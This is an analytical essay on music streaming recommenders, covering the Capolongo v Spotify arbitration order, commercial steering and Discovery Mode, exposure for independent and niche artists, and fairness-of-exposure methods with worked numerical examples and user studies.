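In April 2026, the judge sent the dispute to private arbitration (Koeltl, 2026, *Capolongo v Spotify Memorandum Opinion and Order*). Capolongo had agreed to Spotify's terms when creating an account, and kept using and paying for the service after Spotify gave notice of updated terms. Those terms require individual arbitration and rule out class actions. The judge dismissed the class claims with prejudice, so Capolongo cannot file them again, and put the court case on hold until the arbitration ends. He did not decide whether Spotify had deceived anyone.

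Capolongo estimated her damages at $5 to $21 and objected that starting an arbitration costs $215. Koeltl replied that the court's filing fee is $405 and that the arbitrator can make the loser pay the costs. He added in a footnote that Capolongo's real complaint was that such a small sum gives one person too little reason to pursue a case, and that this was an objection to Supreme Court precedent allowing people to waive class actions.

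Other listeners may still bring their own claims. In June 2026 the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow used an advertisement, *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026), to invite Spotify users to sign up for possible payments of $500 or more. This is advertising, so the allegations and the sum are not evidence of what Spotify did.

Payola could explain Capolongo's experience, but ordinary popularity bias could produce the same recommendations. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing Capolongo's recommendations with what the same system would have chosen without the commercial signals, which Spotify could do but listeners can't.

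### Does a service gain by playing cheaper music?

A service has a reason to favour some rightsholders only if it pays them on different terms. If every rightsholder got the same percentage of revenue for the same share of streams, moving plays from one to another would not save the service any money.

Suppose a service pays major labels 70 cents for each dollar of revenue their streams account for, and independents 60 cents. If majors have 80% of streams, royalties cost the service 68 cents per dollar of revenue. Steering a tenth of all streams from majors to independents cuts that to 67 cents and raises the service's margin from 32 cents to 33. The service profits from the change if fewer than about 3% of subscribers leave because of it.

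Bourreau and Gaudin (2018) analysed this incentive in a theoretical model and found that a service can increase its profit by biasing recommendations towards cheaper content. The published version, *Streaming platform and strategic recommendation bias* (2022), adds that the service can benefit without much actual steering. If listeners are insensitive enough to the bias, the service can credibly threaten to steer them away from an expensive supplier, which weakens that supplier in negotiations over royalties.

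Some evidence suggests that listeners can be insensitive to changes in whose music a service plays. Pandora, an online radio service, ran an experiment for a US royalty-setting case and found that it could play more or less of any major label's music without a significant negative reaction from listeners. However, Pandora's listeners could not choose particular songs. Spotify's listeners can skip a song or search for another, so the service may be able to steer them without driving them away, but they can also override its choices more easily.

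### Independents as a counterweight to the majors

In *Platform Power Struggle*, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024) looked for signs of steering in 3,267 Spotify playlists of new music between 2017 and 2020. Licensing deals are confidential, but many in the industry believe that independent music costs Spotify less. The head of Universal, the largest of the three major labels, has complained that services guide listeners to music that is "less expensive for the platform to license".

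Spotify expanded its own new-music playlists from 778 to 1,225 and roughly doubled the number of places on them. Across all curators' playlists, the number of independent songs tried for the first time rose from almost 2,000 a week to about 4,000, while the number from major labels stayed below 1,000. Through these trials, curators found more independent songs worth promoting, which helps explain why independents' share of playlist promotion grew to more than half.

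The researchers then asked whether independents got more promotion than their success justified. Major-label songs were 14.5 times as likely as independent ones to reach Spotify's global top 200 within a year of their first playlist. They were also about 13 times as likely to appear on major labels' own playlists that had at least 500,000 followers, but only about twice as likely to appear on big playlists run by Spotify and by other curators. Among songs with similar amounts of playlist promotion, those from major labels also did better afterwards.

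Aguiar and colleagues interpret this as a probable bias towards independents, which is consistent with the extra weight Spotify's editors seemed to give them on New Music Friday. But major labels may spend more on radio and advertising, which would help their songs do better after the same playlist promotion. The researchers acknowledge that an unmeasured cause of success could explain the pattern.

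Spotify's staff might have chosen independent songs to give smaller labels a chance rather than to save money. The apparent bias was even stronger on playlists run by other curators, who save no royalties by choosing independent songs, although many of those curators are independent labels with an interest of their own.

Whatever the motive, the change probably shifted royalties between labels. Independent labels outside Merlin, a group that represents many independents, received 13% of Spotify's royalty payments in 2017 and 26% in 2023. Playlists explain some of that increase, though the researchers can't say how much. Their data leave out personalised playlists, so the findings don't show which labels Spotify's algorithms favoured.

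These results seem to contradict Capolongo's complaint that Spotify pushes major-label hits, but both could be true. The complaint concerns personalised recommendations from several years later, and Discovery Mode can make a major label's song cheap too, so a service that prefers cheap music could favour either small or large labels.

### Commissioned and AI-generated tracks

A service could save more by arranging for cheap music to be made. In *The Ghosts in the Machine*, a January 2025 investigation for *Harper's Magazine*, the journalist Liz Pelly suggested that Spotify might be doing this. In Gambato and Sandrini's summary, outside companies would produce inexpensive tracks under the names of "ghost artists", and Spotify would promote the tracks on its own playlists.

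Playlists for studying, exercise or housework would be the obvious place for such tracks, because people pay little attention to who is playing. Engagement data would show little sign of a problem. If nobody skips a commissioned piano piece, it looks as satisfying as the piece it replaced, but the displaced pianist loses the streams and the chance to be noticed.

This kind of steering differs from promoting independent labels because it benefits suppliers the service helped create. The musicians who record the tracks get work, but on terms that give the service a reason to prefer them to everyone else.

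Whether a service saves money by recommending AI-generated music also depends on the licence terms. A generated track that a stranger uploads under an ordinary licence earns the same share of the pool as any other track with as many streams, so recommending it saves the service nothing. Recommending a generated track that the service owns or licenses at a discount would save it money. Services can also exclude generated tracks from algorithmic recommendations. In 2025 Deezer began to do this for fully AI-generated tracks and to label albums that contain them. Such a rule protects human musicians from one kind of competitor, but it doesn't add artists' interests to the recommender's objective.

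### What European law makes services disclose

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must say which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options for changing the parameters. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

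It is less clear how far this covers a music catalogue. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and makes it public. An album that a label supplies under licence fits that definition less well than a playlist or podcast that a user uploads.

Even where it applies, Article 27 does not require a service to publish its formula or numerical weights, or to report how much exposure different artists get. Spotify says on its public page about recommendations that commercial considerations may play a part. A listener can't tell from the page whether those considerations put a particular song in the queue, and an artist can't tell how many places a competitor gained by accepting a discount.

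### Neglect, weighting and steering

A simplified ranking score separates the ways a service can treat artists:

score = predicted satisfaction + a × benefit to artists + c × saving for the service

With **neglect**, a and c are both zero, as in ALS. Artists still gain or lose exposure, but only as a side effect of predicting what listeners will play.

With **deliberate weighting**, *a* is above zero because the designers want some artists to get more exposure than predicted satisfaction alone would give them. Mehrotra and colleagues' fairness term and Mostra's exposure aim are examples, although both come from research and neither is confirmed to be part of the live service.

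With **commercial steering**, c is above zero. Discovery Mode fits this description by Spotify's own account, since it adds a signal favouring songs on which the service will pay less. Mostra's boost aim could do the same if the service chose tracks for their cost, but it could also be used for a tribute to a musician who has just died.

If Spotify promotes an independent song, its objective may include the artist's exposure, the lower royalty or both. One test would be to change the royalty rate while keeping the song, the artist and the listeners the same. If the song's rank changed, the service would be steering listeners towards songs with lower royalties. If the rank changed only when the service relabelled the artist as established, the service would be weighting artists' interests. Outsiders can't run either test, because licence terms are confidential and only the service can see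 how it scores songs for each listener.

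## When does an objective that satisfies listeners harm artists?

An objective is misspecified if it leaves out or mismeasures something that its designers, or the people it affects, have reason to care about. An objective that counts only listeners' satisfaction leaves out artists' interests, even if the service tries to help artists in other ways. This omission doesn't necessarily harm artists, because they can also benefit as a side effect of satisfying listeners.

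The case for harm is strongest when listeners barely care which artist they hear, but the recommender's choice determines whether an artist can keep making music. It is weakest when listeners clearly prefer another artist.

### The argument in symbols

Suppose each listener has one slot to fill, and let xᵤᵢ be the share of listener u's slot that goes to artist i. Each listener's shares add up to 1. A service that cares only about listeners picks the allocation x that maximises

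V(x) = Σᵤᵢ vᵤᵢ xᵤᵢ

where vᵤᵢ is how much listener u values hearing artist i. Artist i's exposure is eᵢ = Σᵤ xᵤᵢ, and the artists' total welfare is

W(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(eᵢ)

where wᵢ converts exposure into income, career prospects and anything else the artist cares about. V and W depend on the same allocation, but the service looks only at V. Its choice will usually differ from the one that maximises V + μW, where μ is the weight that someone concerned about both groups would give to artists.

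If every play is worth the same to every artist, the artists' total welfare, W, is the same however plays are allocated, because the number of slots is fixed. The allocation then affects only which artists benefit. It can change W if, for example, an artist's first hundred plays matter more than the next hundred.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 listeners all value artist A at 10 and each of nine other artists at 9.9. An artist's welfare is assumed to be the square root of their exposure, so each extra play adds less to it than the last.

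| Allocation | Value to listeners | A's exposure | Exposure of each other artist | Artists' total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every slot to A | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 32 |
| Equal shares | 9,910 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No slots to A | 9,900 | 0 | 111 | 95 |

An objective that counts only listeners' satisfaction gives artist A every slot, as in the earlier example of artists with a 51% and a 49% chance of a play. Sharing the slots equally would reduce listeners' value by 0.9% and triple the artists' welfare.

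Equal shares are not always best for artists, though. If each artist needs 200 plays to keep recording and gains nothing from fewer, equal shares would end all ten careers, while giving 200 plays each to five artists would save five. When the artists satisfy listeners almost equally well, listeners have little reason to object to whichever allocation suits artists best.

Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, show that the conflict between listeners' and artists' interests depends on listeners' tastes. If half of the listeners strongly prefer one artist and half strongly prefer another, recommending each listener's favourite is also best for both artists. If all listeners strongly prefer the same artist, giving the other any exposure makes listeners much less satisfied. The conflict is therefore severe only when listeners prefer the same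 artist and the preference is strong.

### Does optimisation destroy whatever the objective omits?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) suggests that leaving something people value out of a machine's objective can be disastrous. The paper models a person who values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps improving that proxy.

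They prove two main theorems:

1. If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the machine could lower it a little more and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy.
2. The person's utility eventually falls below any level you care to name, if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

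Their illustration is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. With starting values chosen for this example, and no attribute able to fall below zero, the machine might go through these stages:

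| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, then leaves the person worse off than at the start.

The model of omitted attributes fits artists' exposure badly, so it does not show that a recommender built only to satisfy listeners will drive artists' welfare to the minimum.

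Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes one person's preferences, whereas listeners and artists are different people. They leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Treating society as the "person" would require deciding how much artists' welfare counts, which is much of what the dispute is about.

The bigger problem is that the theorem about unlimited losses assumes a machine that can lower any attribute without changing the others. A recommender can't do that with exposure, because every slot must be filled, so when one artist loses a slot, another gains it. Optimisation raises a star's welfare even though the objective omits it, just as it omits an unknown artist's. Exposure also cannot fall below zero, so the theorem doesn't apply, although losing all exposure is enough to end a career.

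The result fits better where a service can take something from all artists at once. For example, replacing musicians' recordings with cheap commissioned tracks leaves less exposure for other artists.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies. One is to prevent the machine from changing anything the proxy omits. Applied to exposure, that would freeze every artist at today's level, which would benefit established stars and shut out newcomers. Another is to revise the proxy regularly as circumstances change. They prove that this keeps improving utility under certain conditions, including that the machine wastes nothing and the world doesn't change too much between revisions. A service could similarly check which artists are losing exposure and adjust its objective.

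### Four different faults

People who say that recommenders optimise the wrong thing may mean any of four faults. Only some of these faults would still harm artists if every listener got the music they valued most.

| Fault | Example | Does it survive perfect service to listeners? |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement mismeasures satisfaction | A song people tolerate counts as much as one they love | No |
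| The objective omits artists | A tiny difference in listeners' preferences decides who gets every slot | Yes |
| The horizon is too short | A niche artist gives up, and fans miss the next album | Only if the service looks no further than today |
| The system shapes its own data | A song the service never offers appears to have no fans | Not unless it has shaped listeners' tastes too |

A service that measures satisfaction badly can hurt both artists and listeners. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a service that shows two songs at a time and counts whether the listener plays either. In the model, most listeners dislike niche music, but a few love it. With two popular songs, the chance of a play is 84%. Replacing one with a niche song cuts that to about 76% for listeners who dislike niche music. If fans of niche music are rare enough, the service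 maximises engagement by never showing niche songs.

An alternative policy starts with one song of each kind and drops the niche songs for listeners who don't seem to want them. In the model, for a service that values each visit at 99% of the previous one, switching to this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises listeners' utility by 53.4%. The size of that gain depends heavily on the assumption that, if 1% of listeners love niche music, each of them values it at 99, compared with 1 for popular music. A sounder, more general conclusion is that a count of plays cannot distinguish mild liking from devotion, so it undervalues artists with a few devoted fans.

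*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) describes two other ways engagement can mislead. Content may keep people hooked without giving them much value, or it may take longer to give them what they came for.

A perfect measure of listener satisfaction would still not account for artists' interests. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that exposure can remain unfair even when a recommender predicts every user's preferences perfectly, because ranking magnifies small leads.

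Past exposure can also shape the preferences that a recommender tries to satisfy. If a listener prefers artist A only because the service played A first, perfectly satisfying that listener's current preferences will preserve A's lead.

### Isn't this just competition?

Suppose listeners hear two artists, A and B, and play A because they like A better. B loses income, but A gains it and listeners enjoy themselves more. A bakery that loses customers to a better one across the road is in the same position. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect of some people's choices on other people's incomes through the market, and do not count it as a social loss by itself.

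On this view, designing a recommender only to satisfy listeners is no more wrong than choosing a bakery without considering the other baker's mortgage. Adding artists' welfare to the objective might just make people hear music they like less. Listeners can also have a lot at stake, and in Schnidman's model they are worse off if a chart replaces Spotify's recommender.

An artist has no general right to an audience that prefers someone else, which is a good objection to the idea that losing exposure is a harm in itself. There are four replies to this objection, but they apply only in certain circumstances.

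Customers choose between the two bakeries themselves, but a recommender chooses for the listener when it fills a slot. It may pick artist A over an equally good artist B because A has more past plays. Listeners then gain almost nothing to offset B's loss. But A gains what B loses, so this case shows a loss to artists as a group only if B needed the plays more, as in the square-root example. Otherwise, the complaint is that the outcome is unfair to B, not that it is wasteful.

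**Unequal starting chances.** Competition is easier to defend if better work tends to win. *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, by Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, simulates a platform where all users agree on which creators are best. Each user sees one creator at a time and follows anyone better than the creators they already follow. The outcome counts as fair to the third-best creator, for example, if no more than two others have at least as many followers.

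When the platform recommended creators roughly in proportion to their followers, the creator least likely to get a fair outcome got one in only 57% of simulations. Random recommendations raised this only to 58%, so favouring popular creators was not the main problem. The order in which people saw creators also mattered, because someone who sees the best creator first never follows anyone else. When the platform began by showing each pair of creators in both orders, each order to an equal number of users, every creator got a fair outcome in at least 80% of simulations.

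The model is based on followers rather than plays, and real musical taste is far more varied than in the model. Still, its results support the Music Lab experiment's lesson that early luck can have lasting effects. Luck also affects which local shops survive, but a streaming service can give new artists more equal chances far more easily than a town can give new shops.

An artist who loses listeners on a streaming service with market power can't easily respond as a shop would, by cutting prices or moving. The artist can't offer listeners a cheaper song, because subscribers pay the same whatever they play. The artist could accept a lower royalty from the service through Discovery Mode, but that competes for the service's favour more than for the listener's. Moving to a rival service helps little if most of the audience stays behind.

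Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Music, remark in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) that small creators have little leverage to lobby for less popularity bias. This observation does not measure market power. A service's dominance makes a bad ranking more damaging and harder to escape, but a dominant service might rank artists well, so someone still has to show that its ranking is bad.

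If artists stop making music after losing exposure, the listeners who liked them lose out too. A service that measures only today's plays can miss this later loss.

### What listeners lose when artists leave

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) models a system in which providers, such as artists, leave if the engagement they receive falls below a threshold. It compares a "myopic" policy, which always gives each user the best match available now, with a planned policy, which maximises users' long-run welfare, taking into account which providers will stay.

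Their smallest example has six listeners and three artists, and each artist needs two listeners per period to stay. A perfect match is worth 2 to a listener, and worse matches are worth less. Listener 6 loves artist 3, but everyone else prefers another artist. Under the myopic policy, artist 3 gets one listener and leaves. Listener 6 is then matched with artist 2, whose music is worth 0 to them.

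The planned policy sends listener 5 to artist 3, which keeps that artist going. Artist 2 is now one listener short, so listener 3 moves there from artist 1. The two listeners who move were almost indifferent between artists. Mladenov and colleagues call the small difference ε, and each mover loses 2ε. With ε = 0.1:

| Policy | Total value in the first period | In each later period | Artists who stay |
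|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 10.2 | 8.2 | 2 |
| Planned | 9.8 | 9.8 | 3 |

The planned policy is ahead by the end of the second period, because two listeners give up 0.2 each per period and one keeps a favourite worth 2.

The researchers also simulated 50 providers and about 900 users, with some topics much more popular than others. An average of 11.8 providers survived under the myopic policy and 34.2 under the planned one. Planning also raised average user welfare by 31%, from 48.6 to 63.6. When each extra recommendation in a period was worth less than the one before, the planned policy kept as many as 47 providers. Some users who had been especially well served were worse off under the planned policy, because it sometimes gave them a worse match to keep a provider going.

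A policy that chose providers at random, with better odds for better matches, did even worse than the myopic policy. It could give many providers a little exposure without giving enough of them the amount they needed to stay.

The mechanism is plausible for music, but these numbers are not forecasts. In the model, the service knows everyone's tastes and exactly how much engagement each provider needs, and no new providers arrive. Departing providers also take all their content with them, whereas musicians who quit usually leave their old recordings on the service, so listeners lose only their future albums. New artists may fill part of that gap. Nobody in this line of research has measured how many musicians quit because a recommender passed them over, or how much their fans missed them.

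*Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that both artists and users can leave. Artists' departures can drive away listeners, which shrinks other artists' audiences. In the worst case, always serving users their current favourites achieves a vanishingly small fraction of the long-run engagement that a far-sighted policy would. However, no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible long-run engagement, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

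Optimizing listener satisfaction over a longer period protects artists only to the extent that listeners would miss them if they left. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with two groups of 100 users each and one group of 10. Everyone in the large groups values creator 1 at 0.9. The small group values creator 2 at 0.9 and creator 1 at 0.2. Creator 3 is worth almost nothing to anyone. Creators are likely to leave if they get less than 10% of all exposure.

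If every user is recommended their favourite creator, creator 2 gets only 10 of the 210 users, or 4.8%, and probably leaves. The total value to users would then fall by less than 4%, from 189 to 182, but those 10 users would lose more than three-quarters of the value they receive. Creator 3 also leaves, with little effect on listeners.

If the 10% threshold is a sharp cut-off, a service that planned ahead would keep creator 2. Creator 2 needs 21 users, so 11 have to come from a large group. The most willing group values creator 2 at 0.4, which means each person who switches loses 0.5. Their total loss is 5.5, less than the 7 that the small group would lose without creator 2. If the threshold were 12%, the loss from switching would rise to about 7.6, and a service devoted entirely to listeners' long-run welfare would drop creator 2. Only an objective that gave some weight to the creator's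 own welfare, or extra weight to the small group, could reverse that decision.

### How artists adapt to a ranking

Artists who stay may change what they make. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models producers who know that a service will show each user the item that suits them best. Each producer chooses a genre and a level of quality, then earns one unit for every user won, minus the cost of production.

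Suppose one of two listeners cares only about melody and the other only about rhythm. A song with melody quality a and rhythm quality b costs (√(a² + b²))^β to make, where β controls how steeply the cost rises with quality. A producer could satisfy both listeners with one song with a = b = 1, or make a separate song for each.

| β | Cost of one song for both | Cost of two specialised songs |
|---|---|---|
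| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 |

If β is 2 or less, there is an equilibrium in which every producer makes the same blend of melody and rhythm, and competition for listeners reduces expected profit to zero. If β is above 2, producers make different kinds of songs and can earn a profit because fewer rivals compete for the same listener.

In either case, the recommender serves both listeners as well as the existing songs allow. Zero profit doesn't prove harm, because producers have spent the money on making songs that listeners like better. But the producers in this model have no preferred style. A musician who would rather make melodic songs loses something when only a blend will be recommended, and neither listener satisfaction nor producer profit measures that loss.

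Designers who ignore how creators adapt may also choose the wrong settings. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) simulated a market with strong trends and varied λ, a penalty like the one in ALS. Users did best with a λ of 10 or more when content was fixed, but with 1 or less when creators adapted. In a market of niche tastes, a small λ was best whether or not creators adapted. A heavy penalty in ALS lowers the scores of artists with few plays, so a service that tunes it on a fixed catalogue could handicap those artists more than is good for listeners.

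Ranking by engagement lets artists win recommendations without improving their music. In the model in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), creators can attract engagement by improving their work or by using gimmicks that users dislike. The equilibrium can leave users worse off than random recommendations would, even though the recommender always picks the most engaging item available.

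## Can exposure be shared more evenly, and what does it cost listeners?

Services can share exposure more evenly by changing how they build and order their lists. Listeners lose little when they like the competing songs almost equally, and more when they clearly prefer one. In offline tests, many of these changes reduce accuracy, as moving male artists down the list did in Ferraro's simulations. In the few experiments with people, listeners were not noticeably less satisfied with the changed lists. Those experiments were small or short, so how much listeners would lose in the long run on a music service is still uncertain.

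### Equal exposure for two groups

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, look for the most useful ranking that also satisfies a fairness rule. Their simplest rule requires the average item in each of two groups to get the same exposure. A single order can rarely do this, so the method produces a table of probabilities, and the service draws a new order from it for each list. The exposure of song i is

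exposureᵢ = Σᵣ Pᵢᵣ vᵣ

where Pᵢᵣ is the chance that the song appears at rank r, and vᵣ is the weight of that rank. Among all the tables that satisfy the rule, the service picks the one with the highest total value to the listener, Σᵢ uᵢ × exposureᵢ, where uᵢ is how much the listener values song i.

Suppose a listener has a 60% and a 58% chance of playing two songs by men, and a 50% and a 48% chance of playing two songs by women. With the usual logarithmic weights, the results are:

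| Song | Exposure if sorted by chance of a play | Exposure under the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | −18% |
| Man 2 | 0.63 | 0.47 | −26% |
| Woman 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | +63% |
| Woman 2 | 0.43 | 0.47 | +8% |

The service can achieve this by alternating between two orders. One starts with man 1 then woman 1, and the other starts with woman 1 then man 1. The remaining two songs also swap places. The total value to the listener falls by 2.3%. If the women's songs had only a 10% and an 8% chance of being played, it would fall by 16% under the same rule. Singh and Joachims also warn that the loss can be large.

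Woman 1 gets most of the benefit. As *Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank* (2021) points out, the rule gives every member of a group equal weight in the average, so a large gain for one woman can make up for almost no gain for another. A repair can therefore help a group's stars and do little for its other members. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a thesis on automated decisions more generally, identifies cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness leave certain subgroups significantly worse off. A service could reduce this risk by setting a minimum level of exposure for each artist, or by applying the rule separately at each level of popularity.

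Equal average exposure is also a weaker requirement than it might seem, because it only means that a group's share of exposure matches its share of the available songs or artists. In Ferraro's Last.fm data, ALS already gave women slightly more than that, so a rule that counted slots across the whole catalogue would not increase their exposure.

### Fair shares over many lists

In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) aim for fairness between individuals, with the total attention each one receives over many rankings proportional to their total relevance over the same rankings. A single ranking usually can't achieve this, because attention drops from place to place by amounts unrelated to how good the songs are. But a service can keep a running total for each artist and move up those who have had less attention than their relevance warrants.

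Suppose a listener would play one song with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.50. With the logarithmic discount, the service would put the first song on top in about 52% of lists instead of all of them. If the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.40, it would do so in about 94% of lists. The method mostly changes the order of songs that are nearly tied, so listeners lose little.

*What's in a Query* (2025) adapts the idea to a system that handles many different searches and must reorder the results of each one without knowing which searches will come next. A music service faces a similar problem because it builds lists for one listener after another, and an artist may suit some listeners much better than others.

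Both approaches depend on good estimates of relevance. *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) notes that Singh and Joachims assume the service already has them. If a recommender gives an obscure artist a low score only because the artist has few plays, giving the artist attention in proportion to that score will count as fair even though it keeps the artist obscure.

### Matching each listener's taste for hits

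Calibration makes a recommendation list resemble the listener's history, so someone whose plays are 70% rock and 30% jazz should get roughly that mix. Abdollahpouri and colleagues applied the idea to popularity in *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021). Their method, Calibrated Popularity, sorts items into popular, middling and little-known, then matches the proportions in each person's history. They report that it reduced popularity bias from the point of view of both users and items.

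Most calibration methods reorder a finished list, according to a survey of 53 papers by Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*. The usual formula gives a list the score

(1 − w) × relevance − w × mismatch

where relevance is the sum of the songs' predicted values, and w, between 0 and 1, sets how much calibration matters. A common measure of mismatch is

Σ_g p_g ln(p_g / q_g)

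where p_g is the share of category g in the listener's history and q_g is its share in the list. This is 0 when the two match. To avoid dividing by zero when a category is missing from the list, the service replaces q_g with 0.99q_g + 0.01p_g.

Here is a list worked by hand. Half of a listener's past plays were hits and half were lesser-known songs. The recommender predicts these chances of a play:

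- Hits: H1 0.90, H2 0.85, H3 0.80, H4 0.75
- Lesser-known songs: L1 0.70, L2 0.60

Without calibration, the top four songs are all hits. With w = 0.7, the service fills the list one place at a time, each time adding the song that gives the list so far the highest score.

| Place | Score if it adds the best remaining hit | Score if it adds the best remaining lesser-known song | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
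| 1 | −1.10 | −1.16 | H1 |
| 2 | −0.85 | 0.48 | L1 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.62 | H2 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | L2 |

Putting another hit in second place would leave the list with no lesser-known songs, so the mismatch penalty is large and L1 is chosen by a wide margin. L2 scores only slightly higher than H3 for the last place. The predicted number of plays from the four songs falls by 8%, from 3.30 to 3.05. With w = 0.2, H3 would take the last place instead of L2 and the loss would be only 1.5%, so most of the 8% loss comes from including the second lesser-known song.

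Calibration helps little-known artists only if listeners have been getting more hits than they want. SPREE, a method proposed by Schirmer and colleagues, illustrates this. It adjusts a neural network's internal values while the network is making recommendations. The researchers give the network invented histories, some of popular items and some of unpopular ones. The difference between its average internal values in the two cases gives the direction that corresponds to popularity. A second model estimates whether each person's recommendations are more or less popular than that person's history, and SPREE shifts the values toward or away from popularity to compensate.

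They tested SPREE on two sets of film ratings, one of beer reviews and one of visits to places. It reduced the mismatch between recommendations and histories by 4% to 16%, but the overall popularity of the recommendations stayed almost the same or rose slightly. On three of the four datasets, the recommender had been suggesting items that were on the whole less popular than people's past choices. A simpler version, which pushed everyone away from popular items by the same amount, lowered overall popularity but more than doubled the mismatch on two datasets. A service may therefore have to choose between respecting listeners' taste for hits and giving obscure artists more exposure.

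Most of the researchers work at Amazon Music, but they used no music data. Calibration might do more for little-known musicians, since Lesota and colleagues found that several common algorithms recommend songs much more popular than those in listeners' histories.

### Why nDCG can't measure enjoyment

Suppose the offline test for the list above hid a single play, of H2. Calibration moves H2 from second place to third, which lowers the list's nDCG from 0.63 to 0.50, a drop of 21%. But the listener still gets H2, one song later, and may enjoy L1 before it.

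Conversely, nDCG can stay the same while the list gets much worse. If the hidden song stays in first place, nDCG stays at 1 even if the service replaces the other three songs with music the listener hates.

A small average loss can also be concentrated among a few listeners. A 2% fall in average nDCG could mean that everyone's list is 2% less accurate, or that 4% of listeners have lists half as accurate as before and nobody else is affected. The second case is much more likely to drive people away. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note that studies of calibration usually report only the average, so the effect on individuals is largely unknown.

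### How people respond to repaired lists

Only five of the 53 papers in Corrêa da Silva and Jannach's survey involved people. The most relevant to music, *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test* (Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues, 2024), asked 40 Spotify users to listen to three personalised lists of 25 songs, choose five from each to add to their playlists, and answer questions. A version of ALS made one list, Calibrated Popularity reordered another, and the FA*IR method ensured that the third contained many little-known songs.

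| | ALS | Calibrated Popularity | FA*IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of little-known songs | 0% | 28% | 81% |
| Average number of people in the data who had played each song | 661 | 604 | 179 |

Participants were about equally satisfied with all three lists. The differences were not statistically significant, and the type of list explained only about 0.5% of the variation in satisfaction. People noticed that FA*IR's songs were less popular and less familiar. Unfamiliar songs generally made the recommendations seem worse, but they also gave people more of a sense of discovery, which made them more satisfied. Participants also tended to choose less popular songs from the less popular lists, so adjusting the lists changed which artists they picked as well as which ones they saw.

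This is encouraging, because FA*IR changed the lists drastically. But 40 people are too few to rule out a modest loss of satisfaction. The researchers' test for differences also treated each person's three ratings as if they came from different people, which makes a real difference harder to detect. None of the participants counted as mainstream listeners, the group most likely to miss the hits. The task was also to look for new music, and someone who wants familiar songs while cooking might react differently.

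In another study in the survey, Alves and colleagues recommended films to 500 people. A well-tuned fairness adjustment led participants to choose more low-budget films and fewer blockbusters, and they did not rate the recommendations as worse. They noticed that the recommendations were fairer only when the system told them.

The survey found just one field test of calibration, in which Klimashevskaia and colleagues put Calibrated Popularity into a working service. Ungruh and colleagues mention that the service recommended films. Calibrated Popularity promoted less popular items without reducing the rate at which people clicked on recommendations. But clicks measure engagement and may not reflect satisfaction. Tests like this also tend to last only a few weeks, so they can't show whether people eventually get bored or leave. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found it hard to choose the threshold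 above which an item counts as popular, because a badly placed one can make the adjustment too weak to have any effect.

### Does it help to tell listeners about fairness?

A service could label songs by under-represented artists instead of changing the order, and leave the choice to listeners. In *Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation* (2026), Khan, Herder and colleagues asked 28 people in the Netherlands to rank 20 well-known songs by preference. They later showed participants the same songs with labels for music by women, older music, music associated with LGBTQ+ listeners, and European music not in English. Participants could then change their rankings, but 24 of the 28 did not.

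Khan and colleagues suggest that people like to stick to earlier decisions, and that services should provide such information before listeners choose. The study is a weak test of whether people care about fairness. Participants saw their old ranking and could keep it. The songs were hits, some by stars such as Lady Gaga, so moving them up would not have helped obscure artists. And a label that describes a song as music by a woman doesn't explain that women get less exposure.

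### Giving newcomers a trial

Reordering by predicted appeal can't do much for an artist the system has no data on, so a service has to try the artist out on some listeners. In simulations by Jaoua and colleagues, showing creators in pairs, in both orders, gave all of them a much better chance of a fair outcome than random recommendations did.

The procedure forms every ordered pair of the n creators, n(n − 1) in all, and assigns k users to each pair. Each user sees and follows the first creator, then sees the second and follows them too if they are better than the first. If everyone agrees on quality, the ith best creator has k(2n − i − 1) followers. With three creators and one user per pair, for example, the best has four followers, the next has three and the last has two. Follower counts therefore rank the creators correctly after two recommendations per user, and any algorithm can make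 the later recommendations.

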